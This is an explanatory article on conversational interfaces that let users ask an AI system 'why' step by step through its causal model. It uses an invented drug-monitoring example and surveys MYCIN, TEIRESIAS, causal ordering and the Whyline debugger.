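# Asking an AI system why, step by step: dialogue interfaces for questioning its causal model

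## What does it mean to question an AI system's causal model?

Some AI systems let a person question their outputs. The person asks why a value came out as it did, the system answers with the quantities that produced it, and the person can then ask the same about any of those quantities. These questions follow the links in a causal model, a description of which quantities directly influence which others, and how. Research on these conversations belongs mostly to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use the systems or are affected by their decisions.

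Suppose a hospital program monitors patients on a certain drug. It sounds an alarm for an eighty-year-old and shows a risk score of 76. A nurse types "why?", and the program replies that the drug level in the blood is 15 and the patient is 80. The nurse asks why the drug level is 15. The program replies that the dose is 50 and the kidney function is 50.

The program, the drug and the numbers are invented and have no medical authority. The arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to redo by hand.

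### The equations behind the replies

The program takes the patient's age and dose from their record and computes the other values from them. A second patient, whose alarm does not go off, is used for comparison.

| Quantity | Where the value comes from | The patient | Comparison patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, A | the record | 80 | 60 |
| Dose, D | the record | 50 | 40 |
| Kidney function, K | 130 − A | 50 | 70 |
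| Drug level, L | 0.2D − 0.1K + 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Risk score, R | 4L + 0.2A | 76 | 56 |
| Alarm | sounds when R is at least 60 | sounds | silent |

This is a structural causal model, a causal model with one equation for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes, which are the other variables that appear in the equation. Dose and kidney function are direct causes of the drug level. Age affects the drug level indirectly, through kidney function. Age, kidney function, drug level and risk score form a causal chain, in which each variable is a direct cause of the next. Age also has its own term in the risk score's equation, so it affects the score by two routes.

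*Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) formally defines a structural causal model as a set of exogenous variables, whose causes the modeller has chosen not to explain, a set of endogenous variables, and a function for each endogenous variable that determines its value from the others. One of the paper's examples is the Roman story of Titus Manlius, whose son answered an enemy's insults by fighting a duel and so broke military discipline. The model traces the breach to the duel, the duel to the son's reaction, and the reaction to the insults, where it stops because the insults are exogenous.

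In the hospital program, age and dose are exogenous, so a nurse who asks why the dose is 50 gets no cause, though some doctor presumably had a reason for prescribing it. If a developer added an equation for the dose, the nurse could ask one step further back. Kacianka and colleagues caution that reasoning over such models is "always model relative". Here, the nurse can trace causes only as far back as the builder wrote equations, though there may be earlier causes in the world.

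*Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a doctor asks why a patient called Hans has bad mobility. The model has four variables: age, food habits, health and mobility. Tracing mobility back to health, and health back to age and food habits, gives the reply that Hans moves badly because he is in poor health, mainly because of his age, since he eats well. That reply gives both steps in one sentence. In a step-by-step conversation, the doctor would hear about health first, and about age and food only after asking.

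### Intervention, counterfactual and contrast

A structural causal model can answer other questions besides "Why?" Several of them require an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes and then recomputing the variables that depend on it. *Caliper* (2026), a framework for testing the causal reasoning of language models, describes an intervention as removing the variable's equation and fixing its value. Setting K to 70, for example, is usually written do(K = 70).

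Intervening on a value differs from observing it. Suppose a nurse observes a patient with a dose of 50 and a kidney function of 70. The program's equations imply that the patient is 60 years old, with a drug level of 13 and a risk score of 64. Now suppose someone sets the eighty-year-old's kidney function to 70 in the program. The drug level is again 13, but the age stays at 80 because influence runs only from age to kidney function, so the score is 68.

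A counterfactual question asks what the outcome of a particular case would have been if something had been different. An example is "What would this patient's score have been with a kidney function of 70?", and the answer is the 68 just computed. The computation is this short only because the program involves no chance and both of its inputs are on record. *Caliper* ranks causal queries on three levels: what to expect when we observe a value, what to expect when we set it, and what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known.

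People who ask why often have an alternative in mind, even when they don't state it. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, calls this perhaps the most important finding of his earlier survey of more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other. A contrastive question states the alternative, such as "Why this value rather than that one?", and this changes what counts as a good answer. Miller gives the example of a program that has correctly labelled a picture of a crow. If asked simply for a reason, it might cite the beak, feathers, wings and feet. If asked why it chose crow rather than magpie, it should omit those features, which magpies share, and cite a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring. This is based on the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that the explainer must cite a causal difference between what happened and the alternative that did not.

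Miller separates two forms of contrast, and both apply to the hospital program. A nurse may ask why the alarm sounded rather than staying silent, which compares what happened with a hypothetical. Or the nurse may ask why it sounded for this patient but not for the sixty-year-old, which compares two real outcomes and can be answered from the two patients' records. An adjective can also imply a contrast. When the doctor asks why Hans's mobility is "bad", Zečević and colleagues read the word as "below the average of the population", and check that his mobility of 26.2 is below the mean of 35.6 before they treat the question as valid.

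### Three things "the system's causal model" can mean

The hospital program's equations are meant to describe how kidneys decline with age and how a drug builds up in the blood. The program also uses them to compute its output. A causal model that a system uses to compute its output is an explicit causal model, and replies that report its equations correctly are faithful, meaning that they match the process that produced the output. A faithful reply can still be wrong about the patient. For example, "the kidney function is 50 because the patient is 80" accurately reports the program's calculation, but it is wrong about the kidneys if kidney function in real people does not fall by one point a year.

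Many AI systems contain no such equations. A developer could train a neural network on patient records to predict the same risk score, and the network would have no explicit equation for kidney decline. It would still have a causal structure, because changing an input or an internal value can change its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formally defines a network, together with a distribution of inputs, as a structural causal model. The model's variables are the network's activations (the numbers its internal units take on), and its causal graph is the network's computation graph. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats a simple circuit with four binary inputs in the same way. So "the system's causal model" can also mean the causal structure of the system's own computation.

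That structure may have little to do with causes in the world. When Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call an algorithm's inputs causes of its output, they add that they mean only the technical input/output system. Outside the computer, the thing predicted may well cause the features. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) fits a linear model with five features to data sampled from a known structural causal model. The model fits well (R² = 0.943), and all five features get weights of nearly the same size, between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value, but three of them do not cause the outcome at all. "Because of these five features" is therefore a correct explanation of the model's prediction but a wrong explanation of the outcome, since it includes three features that are not causes.

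A further problem is that nobody can follow a large network's computation value by value. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, counts the exact tracing of a network's computation as successful causal discovery, but notes that billions of low-level nodes are beyond human comprehension and that people need them grouped into fewer, more meaningful variables. One way to avoid this problem is to design the system so that the decisive part of its computation is small. *ARGORA* (2026) arranges the arguments of several language models in a graph, computes each argument's strength by equation, and treats those equations as a structural causal model on which one can intervene. It contrasts the result with a textual rationale composed after the fact. The contrast seems fair for how the arguments are weighed, but the equations do not cover how the language models came to write them.

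The remaining possibility is a reconstructed causal model, which somebody builds afterwards to approximate how a system reaches its outputs. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes causal proxy models as simpler models trained to imitate an opaque model's predictions, both for actual inputs and for inputs altered in some respect. The right altered inputs are often infeasible to obtain, so developers fit the proxy partly to approximate ones, which they create using heuristics or domain knowledge.

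*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examines how badly a reconstruction can mislead. The title refers to a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analyses of the time, found regions predictive of social emotions. In the AI counterpart, a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, was given 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal values to predict, with some success, whether a sentence was positive or negative. The paper collects similar results for causal methods and adds that several incompatible explanations can fit one network equally well.

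The value of an answer therefore depends on which causal model it came from and what the person wanted to find out. Karimi sorts questions by their target. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, while a question about feature weights is about the system. The nurse's "why?" could be either. If she is thinking of lowering the dose, she needs equations that are true of patients, and even a perfectly faithful report of a bad model will not help her. If she suspects that the alarm is faulty, she needs a faithful report of the model's equations, which becomes more useful the worse they are. A reply from a reconstructed model serves neither purpose until someone has shown that the reconstruction fits.

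Karimi goes further and argues that access to the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete and accurate answers to the questions that explainable AI asks. Sufficiency is hard to dispute. The argument for necessity assumes that any two different causal models would give different answers to at least one of those questions, which nearly assumes the conclusion. He presents the result as an ideal to measure methods against, and concedes that the true model is rarely accessible in real applications.

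### Scores without a chain

Most conversational explanation systems work with feature attributions rather than causal chains. When asked "why?", they usually give a score for how much each input contributed to one prediction. LIME, a widely used method, gets these scores by fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, to the system's behaviour around the case in question. SHAP, another widely used method, divides among the inputs the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. It credits each input with its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

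An attribution can leave out how the inputs affect one another, as the hospital program shows. Suppose a developer treats the risk score as a function of three inputs, age, dose and kidney function. Substituting the equation for the drug level gives R = 0.8D − 0.4K + 0.2A + 40. The patient scores 20 points more than the comparison patient, and a SHAP-style attribution with the comparison patient as the baseline assigns 8 of those points to dose, 8 to kidney function and 4 to age. The arithmetic is correct, but the patient's kidney function is lower only because the patient is older, so age accounts for 12 points along the causal chain. If the developer had used only age and dose as inputs, the same method would have given age 12 points. A nurse cannot discover this from the scores 8, 8 and 4, and if she asks why kidney function is 50, the attribution contains no answer.

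*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) explicitly treats a classifier as a causal model of depth 2, with the features on one level and the output on the other, and assumes that the features are causally independent of one another. In such a model, asking "why?" can lead only one step back, from the output to the features.

Computing even these flat scores requires a decision about causes. SHAP measures an input's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it, where "without" means averaging over values the input might have had. Janzing and colleagues ask which values those should be. In their smallest example, a system has two inputs that are always equal, and its output copies the first. Averaging over the values that are likely given the kept inputs gives the second input a nonzero score, although the system ignores it. Its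 score is zero if the kept inputs are treated as set by intervention and the others vary as they normally do. They conclude that intervention is the right notion, contrary to SHAP's original theoretical justification. Their remedy makes the scores reflect how the system uses its inputs, but it is not meant to add links between those inputs and does not do so.

Zečević and colleagues argue that existing explanation methods are not guaranteed to give causal explanations, even when a structural causal model is supplied. Their example is CXPlain, a popular method that its makers present as causal.

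The other common answer is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the inputs that would have altered the output. For the patient, a dose below 30 would have kept the alarm silent. This resembles the answer to a counterfactual question, and the two agree for dose because dose doesn't affect the other inputs. They differ for age because age affects kidney function. A search that changes the age but leaves kidney function at 50 will find no age at which the alarm stays silent, since the score is 60 even at age zero. In the causal model, a younger patient has better kidney function, so at the same dose the alarm stays silent for anyone aged 53 or under.

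Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, screened 1,339 publications on explanation through dialogue and kept 15. Twelve of the 15 systems take why questions. Five use methods that work on any predictive model, and four of those answer with feature attributions. The search dates from February 2023, but later systems look much the same. *SimXAI* (2026), which adds a layer to existing conversational agents, includes the specification of one tool such an agent calls. The tool proposes minimal changes that would flip a prediction. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi describe a conversational explainer whose language model interprets the user's question and chooses between SHAP, counterfactual explanations, and curves that plot the prediction as one feature varies.

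Xuan and colleagues define the scope of an explanation as the set of conclusions it can support. A person may correctly read from an attribution which features mattered most, but then infer that raising a feature with a negative score would improve the outcome, which the scores do not establish. For the hospital program, the scope includes "kidney function contributed 8 points against the comparison patient" but not any claim about what lowered the kidney function.

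Experiments with these systems therefore apply only partly to conversations that follow a causal chain. Results about the conversation itself, such as whether people can phrase their questions or prefer typing to looking at charts, have a fair chance of applying. Results about what people learned are less likely to apply, because they depend on what the answers contained. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard for a heart disease classifier, and gave both the same SHAP scores, counterfactual explanations and what-if analysis. Participants found the chat more accessible but did not recommend replacing the dashboard with it. The study is decent evidence about two ways of accessing the same material, but it does not show whether asking a second "why?" would have helped, because neither interface could give the cause of a cause.

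## How did earlier systems let a user ask why again and again?

Programs that could answer a second "why?" existed by the mid-1970s. The best documented is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN asked the doctor questions during a consultation, and the doctor could stop at any question to ask why the program needed the answer.

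MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who started the program, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a later book on the project, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, let users repeat it, and added a companion command, HOW. This work grew into TEIRESIAS, a program for examining MYCIN's reasoning and correcting its knowledge.

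### Climbing with WHY and descending with HOW

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules supplied by experts. Most rules had a certainty factor, a number up to 1 that measured how strongly the premises supported the conclusion. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity and checked their premises. If a premise was unknown, establishing it became a new goal, and MYCIN looked up the rules for that goal in the same way. If no rule could settle a goal, the program asked the doctor.

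As MYCIN worked, it recorded the steps by which it reached its conclusions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes this record, called a trace, as a history tree. Each node is a goal and lists the question put to the doctor, the rules tried, and why any rule failed. When a rule needs an unknown premise, the goal of finding it out goes below the goal that the rule was serving.

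Their example starts at the fifteenth question of a consultation, which is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN first displays its interpretation of the question, because a bare "why" can mean several things. It then displays the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category, and the rule that connects the question to that goal. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not acquire the infection in hospital, Rule 037 concludes with a certainty of .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes E. coli.

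When the doctor types WHY again, the command applies to the goal in the last reply. MYCIN needs the category to determine the organism's identity using Rule 003. Each further WHY would move up one goal, until it reached the goal of the whole consultation.

The doctor uses HOW to go down the tree. MYCIN numbers the statements in its replies, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN cites Rule 027, with a certainty of .8. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the doctor entered the result. The questions stop there, just as the nurse's stop at a dose taken from the record.

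HOW also lets the doctor explore branches that the climb did not pass through. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, follows a doctor who climbs three steps from a question about the number of organisms in a culture to the goal of deciding which organisms the treatment should cover. The doctor then types HOW for that goal, and the program lists three rules. Climbing alone would have revealed only Rule 095, whose premises led to the original question. Rule 162 has already concluded that treatment should cover an organism called bacteroides, and the program will try Rule 115 later. The doctor can open each of the three rules in turn.

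### MYCIN's WHY and the nurse's "why?"

When the nurse in the hospital program asks why the drug level is 15, the program explains what produced that value. Her question is closer to MYCIN's HOW than to its WHY, since she and a user asking HOW both trace a value back towards the inputs. A MYCIN user asks WHY to learn what a value is needed for. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, translates WHY as "Why do you want this information?"

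Even HOW follows evidence, which need not run in the same direction as causes. A gram-negative stain is evidence about which organism the patient has, but the stain doesn't make it that organism. Clancey reproduces a consultation that shows how confusing this can become. MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection, and the doctor types WHY three times. The replies show that MYCIN would use the answer to decide whether the patient is immunosuppressed, use that to decide whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and use that to decide which organisms are causing the meningitis.

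Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection. Rule 395 goes against this causal order, concluding that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids. Rule 543 follows the causal order, from steroids to the bacteria likely to cause the infection. A doctor who follows this chain by asking why therefore goes from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect, and the replies don't mark the change of direction. Clancey calls MYCIN's rules "links without labels" because the rule language could not record what kind of relation a rule expressed.

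### Questions about a finished conclusion

After the consultation, a doctor could type questions in English about what MYCIN had concluded. In one example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is E. coli. The reply lists three rules, which brought the certainty to .47, then .55, then .74, and gives the last question asked before each conclusion. It also shows that the doctor had suggested E. coli at question 9, with a certainty of .3, so anyone checking the result can see that the doctor's own suggestion is among the program's sources.

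MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it cited the one rule that could have concluded streptococcus and explained that the rule had failed because the organism was not a coccus, a round bacterium. When the doctor asked why not, MYCIN answered that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape. If a question wrongly assumed that MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, such as "Why don't you think that this is E. coli?", the program explained how it had reached it.

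These typed questions each stood alone, whereas the program kept its place in the history tree between repeated WHYs. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the program did not treat the typed questions as a dialogue, so the doctor had to name the organism or culture again in each one.

TEIRESIAS let an expert combine the two, starting from a finished conclusion and asking HOW repeatedly. In the chapter's example, MYCIN has named two possible organisms, and the expert objects to one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that produced it. One of the rule's premises is that the organism's category is unknown, and the expert asks how MYCIN established that. MYCIN had tried two rules for finding the category, and both had failed. The expert opens the first and finds that it applies only to infections acquired in hospital, which this one was not. The second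 applies only to meningitis in very young infants. The expert concludes that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, so a rule must be missing, and begins to write one.

This took three HOWs, and it is the closest of these early examples to questioning an output after the system has shown it. The developers had created the error themselves by deleting the rule, so the example doesn't show how often an expert would find a real one. It also depended on a special setting, because TEIRESIAS listed failed rules only when an expert was looking for errors. The developers thought these rules would not normally help other users.

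### An accurate recap and its limits

The whole method in *Explanation* rests on the assumption that a recap of a program's actions can serve as an explanation if it has the right level of detail. The developers ranked accuracy above comprehensibility and ease of use. They admit they were tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow, but a dressed-up explanation would have been useless for debugging.

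Replies built this way are accurate about what they cover, but WHY and HOW could explain only what MYCIN did with rules. MYCIN chose a combination of drugs partly in ordinary LISP code, which weighed the number of drugs and their side effects against the organisms covered. A doctor could not use these commands to question that part, even though the doctor had come for advice on which drugs to use. Some rules also listed their premises in a particular order so that MYCIN would investigate certain facts first, and the replies did not show this.

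The chapter questions how well programs that mainly calculate can explain their results. A recap of the arithmetic for a complex electrical network would teach a student little physics, because the student would have to interpret each numerical step. The hospital program avoids this problem because it is tiny and each of its variables means something to a nurse.

MYCIN's Rule 050 concludes, with a certainty of .2, that a gram-negative, facultative rod acquired in hospital is pseudomonas. *Explanation* imagines a user asking why that should be true. The reason is that certain bacteria are common in hospitals, but nobody had put that into the system, so this was another question that MYCIN could not answer even once.

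### Clancey's objection

Clancey found the same gap when he reused MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug deposits in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which people consider harmful. MYCIN could follow the rule without this information, and a student who asked about the rule would learn only that it existed.

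He objects that a rule records what to conclude but not why the conclusion follows. The experts weren't necessarily hiding the reasons. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or came up with reasons so slowly that they had evidently not been thinking about them. The causal chain from tetracycline to stained teeth is the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through it each time.

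Only some rules need a causal justification. Clancey separates causal rules from rules that classify an organism by its properties, state definitions, or rely on everyday facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. For the other three kinds, he thinks it is enough to state the property, definition or fact. Causal rules are harder to justify because one can always divide the chain further, so somebody has to decide where to stop. The tetracycline explanation, for example, soon reaches chemical bonding.

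MYCIN also lacked reasons for the order in which it tried rules. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a doctor had wanted to know why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true answer could have been that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543.

Clancey doubts that rewriting the rules to make MYCIN reason through the causal steps would always work. Doctors often deduce how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis, so a program that had to establish the route first would need information that it could get only at the end. He instead describes a program that takes 40 of MYCIN's rules for bacterial meningitis and restates their premises as steps in the process of infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program explains that organisms from the mouth and throat can reach an alcoholic's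 lungs in inhaled secretions, and that the patient is more susceptible to infection.

These explanations would probably satisfy a student better than the bare rule. But MYCIN used none of that information to reach its conclusion, so the explanations are claims about the human body, not about what the program did. A doctor who suspects an error in the program still needs the rule. An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this explanation, though he considers it a useful memory aid.

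### A causal network cut to fit the user

In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe build causal knowledge into the system. Their prototype, first described in 1982, reasons with a network of rules and labels each rule by type, which supplies the information Clancey found missing from MYCIN's links. A cause-effect rule goes from a cause to what it produces, and an effect-cause rule goes from a finding back to a possible cause.

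The program's answer depends on the type of rule it used. Suppose a user asks why raised bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus implies that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. This rule infers a cause from its effect, so the program first explains how the cause produces the effect. The breakdown puts bilirubin compounds into the fetus's blood, and they pass from there into the surrounding fluid. The program then explains why the inference is less certain than the mechanism by listing other possible sources of the bilirubin, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury.

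The prototype also shortens a causal chain to suit the user. In the main example, the chain runs from overactive parathyroid glands to the kidney stones they cause. The system's builder scores each concept for complexity and importance. The user states an expertise level, *E*, from 1 to 10. The program includes a concept if its complexity lies between *E* and *E* + 2, or if its importance is at least *E* + 2. It always includes the two ends of the chain. When the user asks for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rises by another 2.

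| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | – | – | mentioned |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | mentioned | mentioned |
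| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | – | mentioned | mentioned |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |

At expertise 3, the answer has two links: high blood calcium causes the stones, and the overactive glands cause the high blood calcium. At expertise 6, high blood calcium is too simple to be included for its complexity, but the system still includes it because of its importance.

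When the program leaves out a concept, it generates a new statement to bridge the gap. One such statement is "High blood calcium causes kidney stones", which skips the step between them in the network, urinary calcium. The omission seems harmless in a quick overview, but a user looking for a place to intervene would want to know about that step and would have to ask for more detail to find it. No setting can restore what the builder left out of the network. Wallis and Shortliffe point out, for example, that their chain omits an effect of parathyroid hormone on the kidney. The hormone makes the kidney retain calcium, which tends to lower urinary calcium rather than raise it as the chain does.

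TEIRESIAS had an earlier control for detail that let a doctor type WHY 4 to climb about four-tenths of the way to the top goal in one answer. The program measured the length of each step as the negative logarithm of the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a certainty of 1 and a length of zero, so the program treated it as adding no information, and treated less certain rules as adding more. If the jump was too large to follow, the command EXPLAIN went through the same reasoning in smaller steps. *Explanation* acknowledges that the measure had no formal justification and ignored what the user already knew. Wallis and Shortliffe, who report that people seldom used the control, would prefer the system to judge when a summary is appropriate.

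Wallis and Shortliffe's scheme still depends on users rating their own expertise and on scores that the builder assigns by hand, whereas later interfaces choose the level of detail in other ways. Wallis and Shortliffe report no trial of whether their scheme helped users. The project surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. This is evidence that physicians wanted explanations, but it does not establish whether asking WHY helped them understand the advice.

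### Finding causes in equations

In Wallis and Shortliffe's system, the builder had to enter the direction of every causal link. Engineers usually describe a device with equations, which have no causal direction. For example, the hospital program's K = 130 − A is equivalent to A = 130 − K.

*Constraints* (Steele and Sussman, 1978) presents an interactive system built on relations of this kind. In *The Definition and Implementation of a Computer Programming Language Based on Constraints*, Steele compares such a program to a network of devices joined by wires. Each device computes whatever it can from the values on its wires and passes the results on. A device for the rule that age and kidney function add up to 130 would compute either one from the other.

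Steele and Sussman's system traces a contradiction to the constraints responsible by analysing dependencies, meaning the values and constraints each deduction relied on. A program also needs a record of dependencies to answer "why?" repeatedly, so that it can go from a value to the values used to compute it, and then do the same for each of those. But the order of computation may differ from the order of causes. If someone entered a kidney function of 50 into the network, it would deduce an age of 80. An explanation based on the dependency record would then give the patient's kidney function as the reason for their age, which would describe the calculation accurately but make no medical sense.

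Gautier and Gruber (1993), in *Generating Explanations of Device Behavior Using Compositional Modeling and Causal Ordering*, describe a program that gives ordinary-language answers to queries about the simulated behaviour of physical devices. It works out the direction of causation from the equations using causal ordering, a method that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. The method starts from the variables that the modeller has declared exogenous. It finds the smallest group of equations that can be solved from those variables alone, places the newly solved variables next in the order, and repeats the search with them included.

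In the hospital program, the procedure starts with the two exogenous variables, age and dose, from which it can solve only the equation for kidney function. It can then solve the equation for the drug level, and after that the one for the risk score. This recovers the program's causal chain even if someone has shuffled the equations and rearranged their terms.

The result depends on which variables the modeller declares exogenous. If they choose kidney function and dose instead, the same procedure puts age after kidney function, and the program would again explain the patient's age by their kidneys. The modeller no longer has to draw every arrow, but choosing the wrong exogenous variables will still produce wrong causes. The method also finds no order within a group of equations that have to be solved together, and devices with feedback often have such groups.

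The other half of the method is to explain a number by a physical process or a component's state, so that the user doesn't have to read the equation. *Machine-generated Explanations of Engineering Models* (Gruber and Gautier, 1993) describes a system called DME, which helps an engineer assemble a simulation from a library of model fragments. Its explanation program can give such answers because it has access to the derivation of each equation from those fragments. It could, for instance, attribute a change in pressure to flow through an open valve. This partly meets Clancey's objection, because the program can show where a link comes from as well as that it exists. Gruber and Gautier also stress that they did not craft a separate causal model for explanation. The answers come from the model that runs the simulation, so they can be faithful to it.

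### Whyline: choosing questions from the output

In the systems described so far, users either applied a fixed command or had to think of a question. The Whyline, a debugging tool by Amy Ko and Brad Myers, generates the questions from what a program has done. It is meant for programmers who can see that an output is wrong but don't know which code caused it. With an ordinary debugger, they have to guess a cause and then inspect the code to check the guess. Ko and Myers wanted them to start from the output, which is the one thing they are sure about.

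*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) introduced the Whyline for Alice, a programming environment in which beginners build animated three-dimensional worlds. When something unexpected happens, the user opens a menu of "why did" questions about things the objects in the world did and "why didn't" questions about things the code could have made them do. A user who expected a character to shrink can pick the question of why it didn't, without knowing which line of code should have shrunk it.

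The Whyline answers a "why did" question by working backwards through a record of the program's run. It uses slicing, which selects the parts of a program that could have affected a particular value. Dynamic slicing restricts the selection to what mattered in one actual run. It traces a value back to the data used to compute it, and an action back to the test that allowed it to happen.

Both kinds occur in the hospital program. The alarm depends on the test of the risk score, and the score depends on the data used to compute it, back to age and dose. All of these belong to the slice for the alarm. If the program also printed the patient's name, that step would not belong to the slice, because it would not affect the alarm.

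A record of the run is not enough to answer a "why didn't" question, because it contains no event to start from. The Whyline must also search the code for places where the missing action could have occurred, then find what kept the program from reaching them. Often the reason is a test that came out false. The user can then ask why it was false, which is a question about events that did happen. MYCIN similarly explained the absence of streptococcus by naming a rule and the premise that had failed.

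A slice of a large program can be far too long to read. *Debugging Reinvented* (Ko and Myers, 2008) extended the tool to Java, a language that professional programmers use, and let the user go through the answer one event at a time. The user selects something in the recorded output, such as a line drawn in the wrong colour, and picks a question about one of its properties. The tool shows the events that led to it and the code responsible. Selecting one of those events brings up more questions, such as why it happened or where a value it used came from. The nurse's repeated "why?" has the same structure, except that in the Java tool the user picks each question from a list.

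The Whyline is also the only one of these systems with experiments on whether asking repeatedly helps people finish a task. In the Alice study, participants built a simple Pac-Man game, and Ko and Myers compared people who met the same bugs with and without the Whyline. Debugging was nearly eight times faster with the Whyline, and its users completed 40% more of the tasks. Each group had only a handful of people, so one unusually slow or quick participant could change the ratio considerably. The speedup also applies only to the matched bugs, not to building the whole game.

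In the first Java evaluation, novice programmers with the Whyline finished a debugging task twice as fast as expert programmers without it. The experts' greater skill should have made them faster, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. However, the evaluation used only one task, and its bug might have suited the tool, for example by leaving a visible mark on the screen for the user to click on.

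Ko and Myers (2009) tested the tool on harder material in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*. Twenty people investigated two bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program of about 150,000 lines, half with the Whyline and half with a conventional debugger. Those with the Whyline succeeded about three times as often and worked about twice as fast. This is the most persuasive of the three studies because it used a real program with real bugs. However, it covered only two bugs, and both had symptoms that a user could see and point to.

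All the participants were programming or could read code, which a nurse or a loan applicant usually can't do. The studies measured whether people found the cause of a fault and how long they took. Recent user studies of explanation systems more often test what people have understood, which is harder to measure than whether they repaired a bug. The Whyline also had an advantage that many AI systems lack, because the events it recorded were the program's actual steps, and each led to a line of code that somebody had written and could change.

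## How is a why question answered from a structural causal model?

To answer "why?" about a value, a program with a structural causal model starts from that value's equation. It compares each direct cause's value with its value in another case and works out how much each cause contributes to the difference in outcome. If the user then asks about one of the causes, the program repeats the procedure with that cause's equation.

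### The nurse's questions, one at a time

The nurse in the hospital example has both patients' records. She asks why the eighty-year-old's risk score is 76 rather than 56, the sixty-year-old's score. The program uses the equation R = 4L + 0.2A, where R is the risk score, L is the drug level and A is age. The older patient's drug level is higher by 4 and their age by 20, so the program replies that 16 of the 20 extra points come from the drug level and 4 from age.

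She then asks why the drug level is 15 rather than 11. The equation for drug level is L = 0.2D − 0.1K + 10, where D is the dose and K is kidney function. The dose is 10 higher, which raises the drug level by 2, and kidney function is 20 lower, which raises it by another 2. Each unit of drug level adds 4 points of risk, so dose and kidney function account for 8 points each.

Finally, she asks why kidney function is 50 rather than 70. Age is the only cause in the equation K = 130 − A, so the 8 points from kidney function are also due to age.

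Age therefore accounts for 12 of the 20 points and dose for 8. The first reply attributed only 4 points to age and did not mention dose. A nurse who stopped there would have concluded that age hardly mattered, when it was the larger of the two original causes. Every reply was accurate, but "4 from age" covered only age's own term in the score's equation, and the first reply did not mention that age had also raised the drug level.

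Adding up the replies would also mislead her, because 16, 4, 8, 8 and 8 come to 44, which counts the same points again at each step of the chain. To get the right total, she has to replace the drug level's 16 points with the points for its causes, then replace kidney function's 8 with the points for age.

### Direct and total effects

The 4 points are the direct effect of age on the score, and the 12 points are its total effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes the total effect as what happens to the outcome when someone sets the cause by intervention and everything downstream responds. For the direct effect, all other factors stay fixed, so the cause can influence the outcome only through the link that joins them directly.

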